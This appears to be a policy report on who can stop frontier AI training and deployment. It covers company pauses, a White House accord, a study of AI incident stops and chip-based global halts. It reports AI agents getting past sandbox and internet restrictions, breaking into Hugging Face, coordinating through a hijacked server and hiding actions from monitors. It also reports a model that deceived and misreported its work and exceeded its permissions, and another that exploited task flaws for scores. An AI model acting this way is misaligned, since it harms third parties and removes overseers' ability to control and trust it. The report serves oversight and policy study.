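The Chinese state has much more leverage over companies than its AI rules provide. In November 2020, regulators suspended the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, regulators had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from app stores days after it listed in New York. Neither company challenged the decision in court. Officials could very probably stop a training run at Alibaba or DeepSeek with a phone call, at least if the hardware were in China.

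There is no public evidence that they have done so because a model was dangerous. That absence is weaker evidence than it would be in the United States, since a private instruction might never become public and a company would have good reasons not to mention it. But the government's published policy is to promote AI, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for companies and public services to adopt it throughout the economy.

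Pressure from the Chinese government seems to have accidentally slowed at least one frontier model. According to press reports in August 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia. The training run failed for technical reasons, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, and the model was late. The officials wanted China to depend less on American hardware, but the episode suggests they could deliberately slow a developer by controlling which chips it uses.

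Chinese control, like any other government's, is weakest after a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do.

The table compares the powers in each jurisdiction as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Stage | Legal power | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Training | None clearly; the Commission claims authority if a model escapes and affects the EU market | No; only requests for information |
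| EU | Release | The Commission can keep a model off the EU market | No |
| EU | Running system | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU; privacy regulators can stop data processing | AI Act: no. Privacy law: yes, against ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 |
| UK | Training | Emergency regulations for up to 30 days | No |
| UK | Release | None based on a model's capabilities | No |
| UK | Running system | Privacy and online safety law, or emergency regulations | No known shutdown of a frontier model |
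| China | Training | No specific power to halt it; strong informal leverage | No known case of a halt over safety |
| China | Release | Security assessment and filing before public launch | Yes, routinely, mainly over content |
| China | Running system | Regulators can suspend a service | Yes, over content |

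## Do AI companies restrain themselves?

An AI company can stop its own training run without a new law or a court order. Its staff know what is running and where, and its executives can give the order to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in the second half of 2026. All the stops were partial, and each company decided for itself when to restart.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI first cut back its use of frontier models right after the Hugging Face breach in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running them in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then let projects resume one by one.

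In early August, OpenAI got a second reason to slow down. After new tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised under this policy to pause development when a model reached that level, to give it time to work out further safeguards.

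On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the software rewards good results. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold and that its new safeguards made the model safe enough to release.

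Outsiders disagreed about the value of the August announcement. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called it "the case for safety by press release", while the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but said the follow-through would matter, according to the technology site tbreak.

### The September pause and its end

Under rules OpenAI introduced in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

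On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That was about two hours over the limit OpenAI had announced less than five weeks earlier.

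OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It planned to resume after confirming that the gap was closed and further testing its defences. It abandoned training of the model involved in the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, links the pause to a different disclosure, made hours earlier, about agents that had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. Both may have contributed, but OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the September 20 run.

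OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on September 20, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. It decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

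OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their isolated test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed. This is good evidence that the pause achieved something. It is also evidence that OpenAI's restart of its largest run in August was premature, since it had just finished strengthening the same kind of environment and had missed these flaws.

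On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, reported more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

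### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

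The decision kept the model from customers, but OpenAI is still refining the underlying model and may use the work in later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI also had a fairly clear commercial motive for shelving it, because few customers want an agent that misreports its own work. A model that was dangerous to the public but reliable for its users would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

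### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests. It said a month later that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic took a larger step in the autumn, without any incident to prompt it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026,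 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has kept smaller-scale research going, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. But the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. It says it has fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

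Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, a delay meant to slow recursive self-improvement. The company has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently suspended public releases of new ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
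|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face breach; Astra's cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks; largest run until August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | Agent got around internet restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Apparently, services to customers | Until October 1; 11 days at most |
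| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Public release | Work on the underlying model | No new date |
| Anthropic, August | Followed break-ins by Claude during tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Apparently, lower-risk training | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

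In every case the company itself made the decision. No outsider is known to have confirmed that any of these runs stopped, or that nothing similar was running elsewhere. The companies probably told the truth, since hundreds of employees would have known about a lie, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence. The marketing firm SmarterX speculates on its blog that other labs are probably slowing down quietly, but nobody outside those labs could tell whether this is right.

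### What the companies had promised

OpenAI followed its written policy in August but began changing it at the same time. The company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the document dates from 2023, so there is good reason to update it, and OpenAI says it wants a broader approach that covers training as well as release. The new version could be stricter, but it could also drop the promise to pause, which OpenAI could do without anyone's consent.

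Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for requiring a developer to pause only if it is clearly ahead. If the most careful developer stops while its rivals are close behind, a less careful one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But this condition is least likely to be met in a close race, when companies are also most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same rule and no one was clearly ahead, none of them would have to pause.

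Anthropic delayed pretraining in November even though the February policy probably didn't require it to, given Amodei's own account of how close the competition is. OpenAI did have a promise in force when it paused, but both decisions depended on what the executives thought at the time. The written policies have therefore been a poor guide to what the companies would do.

The wording still matters for enforcement, because a company that has promised less gives California less to enforce under SB 53.

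### Calls to slow down together

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SmarterX. It appeared after the Hugging Face breach and called for coordinated pacing between countries. In August, OpenAI described its own two-week pause as "pacing model development". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries should start working out how to coordinate such slowdowns, Forlini reported.

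Amodei made a more detailed proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps:

1. Developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
3. Governments cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, so no single company could promise them.

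**Embedded evaluators** would be independent experts with the same access as a company's employees. They could check whether staff follow the safety rules day to day, whereas ordinary evaluators usually test a model the company has chosen to hand over. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI on September 20 might have seen that the automatic stop had failed, and could later have confirmed that the wider pause was real. But embedded evaluators could not stop a run unless the company or a law gave them that power.

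The companies have only partly kept this promise. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, UNN reports. A METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Without the agreement, the public would probably not have had this valuable independent estimate of recursive self-improvement. But agreeing to be evaluated falls short of granting permanent, employee-level access. At OpenAI, a pilot review by METR and Redwood found serious flaws, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, which suggests that they weren't following the work from inside.

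Access by invitation is also weaker than the access the European Commission can demand, because a company can withdraw its invitation to METR but is legally bound by the AI Act while it sells in Europe.

In his November essay Amodei argued that voluntary measures are not enough and proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. The law would also require embedded evaluators.

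Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would be harder to enforce than Amodei's tests, because there is no agreed way to measure this.

Neither company wants a halt. Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

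### Could rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

American competition law lets a company delay its own products, but an agreement between competitors to delay theirs is much riskier. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to release nothing new for six months, it would look a lot like an agreement to limit output, which courts usually treat as illegal without weighing its benefits. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

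A safety purpose might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court replied that defendants can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because the race is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

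Companies have more freedom to share information about security flaws or develop common safety tests, since neither keeps a product off the market. There are also several ways to make a real agreement on pace lawful:

- Congress could exempt such agreements, or set the pace by law, as Amodei wants. Companies that slowed down because a statute told them to would not be colluding.
- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. This would not stop customers from suing.
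- The president can approve voluntary agreements between competitors under the Defense Production Act, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

The first route needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the second and third need the administration's help. President Trump has shown no interest in a coordinated slowdown. In late September he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that the people asking for a slowdown "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". The agreement his administration offered the companies a few days later was about safety controls.

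### The White House accord

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes four points built around internal controls and independent audits. The companies agreed to:

- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment;
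- give their oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking or improperly accessing other systems;
- let a third party assess them; and
- have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on how the controls are working.

These commitments originally had no public timetable. On December 3 officials met the companies and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026):

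| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment and prevent unexpected access to digital systems |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance, which the companies "will aim to" do |

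The White House announced no penalties for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that his list of agencies that would deal with misuse included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the agency that could most plausibly treat a broken public promise as deception.

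None of the reported commitments would require a company to pause training or hold back a model. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that California's Government Operations Agency has suggested reconsidering. The board committees might be more useful. A board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, and directors who have read an alarming audit report will find it hard to say later that they didn't know. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

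### What stopping costs

Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest initial share sale in history, raising $81.3 billion. Its shares later fell below their offer price of $83, according to UNN. Shareholders who bought expecting rapid growth are unlikely to welcome a long pause in development.

The company's computing contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams that draws on Reuters' review of the draft prospectus. Anthropic would therefore owe more than $400 billion even if it never trained another model. In the prospectus, it also reportedly told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". According to the opinion piece, once pension funds and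 index funds own the shares, millions of investors will have a reason to oppose any slowdown.

This is a strong argument against a halt but a weaker one against a short pause in training. A company that stops training can use the same chips to serve its customers, so they still bring in revenue. OpenAI's products seem to have kept running during both of its pauses. The company would lose revenue later if it fell behind and customers moved to a competitor with a better model.

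Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure affects safety decisions before anything goes wrong. According to New York Times reporting that Duball summarises, OpenAI ignored concerns about model security that employees raised months before the Hugging Face breach. Emails seen by the newspaper show executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

The stops also had downsides for the companies. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, and says that the tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its share sale, when bad news about its next model was especially unwelcome. Short-term profit alone does not easily explain these decisions, although both companies also had to consider lawsuits, regulators and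 their own employees.

Still, the longest planned delay is about six weeks, and Amodei says US companies are typically up to a few months apart, so a company can stop for that long and expect to keep its place. The 14-day waiting period is probably a better guide to how much Anthropic will restrain itself alone, because it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has recommended. UNN attributes the difference to investor pressure to release new models quickly.

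## When an AI system causes harm, who stops it?

Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents in which an AI system was central to some harm. Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of them (about 80%). Agencies, governments and courts stopped it in 99 (about 8%).

### How Perez counted

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The database collects reports of harms and near misses that would not have happened without an AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the remaining 1,400 independently of each other.

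The models answered three questions about each incident:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents in which it was incidental, which left 1,213.
2. What stopped the system, if anything did?
3. Could anyone have stopped it? If the means of stopping it didn't exist, was the missing piece a technology or a legal power?

Perez fixed the questions before the coding began. When the models disagreed, he applied written rules that he had registered before using them on the full set of incidents. He wrote those rules after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, so what he saw there could have influenced them.

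Perez defined a stop narrowly, excluding apologies, later patches, lawsuits and the withdrawal of a system after the harm was over. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop. Yet he did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. Both companies acted after the harm, so it is hard to see why he counted only one. Perez says that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share with no stop to about 86%.

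### Who acted, and what was missing

In 76 of the 241 incidents where the system was stopped, a private company or institution made the decision. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. Agencies or other executive authorities ordered 58 of the stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from an automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing in the data to the popular idea of a kill switch.

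Perez classified none of the incidents as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents that were not stopped, somebody had the means to act and didn't use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either nobody had the legal power to require it (506) or nobody had built the technology to do it (126).

One of his examples of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but courts kept using it for years. Turning it off would have been technically easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

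The balance between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system:

| | Legal power missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By system** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
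| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row matters most for frontier models, but it covers only 35 incidents. Of the 30 in which the technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A car that fails to recognise a lorry in time has little in common with an AI agent moving through a company's network, so these numbers are weak evidence of whether frontier agents lack a technical stop.

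Agentic systems were also stopped more often than non-agentic ones, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. His data end in May 2026, before the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer.

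### How reliable are these figures?

The database contains only incidents that somebody reported. If an engineer notices a fault and switches a system off before it hurts anyone, there is usually nothing to report, so the database will contain few successful stops. It includes near misses but doesn't label them, and nobody knows what share of the entries they make up. It also leans towards recent and visible harms such as deepfakes.

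Machine coding adds a second source of error. Claude and Codex agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category. That is a fair defence of the first figure, since four in five incidents had no stop, but a weaker one of the second, because the answers about feasibility were spread more evenly. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed his coding of five.

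The split between legal and technical gaps is the weakest of the main results. Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. He also had a rule that deepfakes and similar content on platforms counted as legal gaps, although he accepts that reliably screening out such content in advance isn't technically feasible. Someone who gave that more weight would classify many of these cases as technical gaps. The 80% figure is much more reliable, at least as a description of the database's contents.

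### What the forty legal instruments omit

Seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey have binding stopping requirements: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. California's requirement has little to do with danger. A provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

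Only three of the seven laws reach a system while it is running:

- The **EU's AI Act** gives its stop button for high-risk systems to the people who oversee the system for the company using it. No public authority may press it.
- **South Korea's** Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The act doesn't say which agency should take the lead.
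- **Vietnam's** law, in force since March 2026, has the most complete division of duties. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require a suspension or recall themselves.

Perez lists six points at which an AI agent can be stopped: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. None of the forty instruments covers the servers, chips or power supply. None provides for action at several points at once, even though an agent cut off at one may continue operating through another.

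The laws also leave much of the judgment to the company. Under the EU rules for high-risk systems, a firm using a system must suspend it if the firm has reason to think it presents a risk, but the firm has no independent way of finding out. A provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died and two in some of the gravest cases. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, incident reports go to a state office, but neither law specifies what the office should do with them.

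The survey's count of seven out of forty is better evidence that AI-specific law is limited than that governments are powerless. It leaves out laws regulating older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. Regulators used such laws for some of the clearest stops in Perez's own incident data. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. Commerce also relied on older law, in this case export controls, when it acted against Anthropic in June.

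### The 2026 incidents

The table covers four episodes at OpenAI and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Times are in UTC.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Halt | Notice to a government | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over an internal OpenAI server | June 26 | June 27 | July 5 | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | About July 13–15, by Hugging Face; OpenAI found its link on July 20 | By July 16 | By July 16, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | Hugging Face |
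| Agents spread through OpenAI's own systems | July 19 | July 19, 12:03 | From July 19, 17:37 | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations during tests | Before July 30 | By July 30 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations |
| Agent in an OpenAI training run gets past internet restrictions | September 20 | September 20, within minutes according to California's lawsuit | About two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | Unknown | OpenAI |

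The Hugging Face breach has the most detailed record, mainly because OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline. The intervals below come from that timeline and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure doesn't give the exact day of detection, but Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

| From | To | Interval |
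|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert about its agents, June 27 | First break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 | 14 days |
| First break-in | Detection by Hugging Face | 2 to 4 days |
| First break-in | OpenAI's next alert, July 19 | 8 days |
| First break-in | OpenAI finds the link, July 20 | 9 days |
| Hugging Face tells law enforcement, by July 16 | OpenAI finds the link | At least 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert on July 19 | It begins stopping the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes |
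| OpenAI's alert on July 19 | It stops all training and inference on the main model involved | 6 days |

#### The stop OpenAI didn't use

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of an internal server that supplied software packages.

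A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, June 27. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that its agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. The agents kept their access for another eight days, until the server failed under their load and responders took it offline.

OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the public internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, and they broke into Hugging Face three days later.

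Someone could have stopped this, but nobody did, as in 340 of the incidents in Perez's data. OpenAI had the authority and the technical means, and its responders had much of the information. But the company says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. The information didn't get across to the people best placed to order a halt, even though they worked for the same company as the people who knew about the agents' behaviour.

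#### The victim acts first

The intrusion at Hugging Face ran over a weekend. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded private code. Hugging Face detected them with the help of its own AI monitoring, removed them, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines. Few victims could have done that. A hospital or a small firm might have taken far longer to work out what had happened, so Hugging Face's speed is probably a poor guide to how quickly other victims could respond.

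Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on July 17 and found evidence of its own involvement on July 20. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters OpenAI realised on July 16, after reading Hugging Face's post. If they are right, OpenAI knew for about three days before it began stopping the evaluation, which would be much harder to excuse than not knowing.

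OpenAI's version is more detailed, but the company has an obvious interest in the answer, and the sources for the other version are anonymous. The outside review by METR and Redwood can't settle which version is right. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period also excludes the June 27 decision to let the earlier run continue.

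#### How long a full stop took

OpenAI's next alert, on July 19, was about agents inside its own systems. Over the following five and a half hours, the agents took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Responders then began shutting down the evaluation.

OpenAI's staff had to act in several places, much as Perez's six points would suggest. By the end of July 20 they had blocked the evaluation from running, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made, and restricted the research environment's access to outside networks. By July 23 they had reported every workload using that family of models shut down. On July 29, ten days after the alert, they found another version of the model still in use and shut that down too. It took this long even though OpenAI ran the models itself and wanted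 them off. An official trying to stop an unwilling company would presumably need longer, and would have no easy way to learn of a version that everyone had missed.

OpenAI responded faster in September, when staff stopped the run on September 20 within hours, but they still took much longer than the company's new limit allows. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, Axios reports. But its staff had an alert two weeks before the breach and decided to let the run continue. Under the newer rule, responders pause an activity unless they can establish that the alarm is false, which addresses that mistake more directly than better detection does.

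Detection isn't solved either. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Twenty attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitor reliably caught only eight, according to Axios. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the monitor might do better against ordinary misbehaviour, but relying on that would be unwise with a model that can plan around its monitor.

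### Do regulators prevent harm?

The victim or the developer ended each of the 2026 incidents above, in the cases where it is known who did. The FBI learned of the Hugging Face breach from the company, which had already detected the intrusion.

This table doesn't measure how often regulators prevent harm, because it includes only incidents where prevention failed. If government testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, there may be no incident to record. The table also omits the June order against Anthropic's models, because officials were acting on a feared misuse and no known harm had occurred. Outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any harm.

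Companies can also halt their own work without disclosing it at the time. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back some training of a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026, after finding that it exploited flaws in its tasks to get better scores. In April the company froze some of its training environments. It disclosed neither step until August 31.

The table is also lopsided because four of its five rows come from OpenAI, which published an unusually full account of what went wrong. A developer that had as many escapes but published less about them would look safer.

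## Could governments halt frontier training worldwide?

If the United States and China both wanted to stop frontier training everywhere, they could probably do it for at least a few years. Frontier training takes a huge number of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. But so far the two governments have agreed only to talk and to warn each other about incidents. A halt gets harder to enforce as chips spread and training methods improve.

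### Why the proposals centre on chips

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. He said the data centre is larger than Central Park. A developer can't easily hide a building that large or the electricity it uses, unlike weights or an algorithm, which it can copy onto a disk.

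The chips also pass through several steps that only a few companies can carry out:

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Making the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, using mirrors from Zeiss in Germany |
| Fabricating the most advanced processors | TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
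| Packaging processors and memory together | Mainly TSMC |

Building a rival supply chain would take a long time. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that one of ASML's machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that a leading chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on expertise that is hard to replicate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that nobody could currently build a secret plant to make frontier AI chips.

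Governments could also target AI without shutting down the rest of the electronics industry. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). A limit on packaging or memory would therefore mostly affect AI, whereas closing the processor plants would also stop phone and laptop production.

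China is the country most likely to build its own supply chain, but it is far behind. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States.

### A ceiling on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that would put a limit on training compute. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. The treaty would treat training runs according to their size:

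- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone could carry out a smaller run without asking.

The ceiling is a tenth of the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is also lower than the training compute of some models already available to download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). People could keep using those models but could not train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

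To enforce the ceiling, intelligence agencies and police would first look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored data centre. Officials would track new chips from the factory to make sure they went only to monitored sites.

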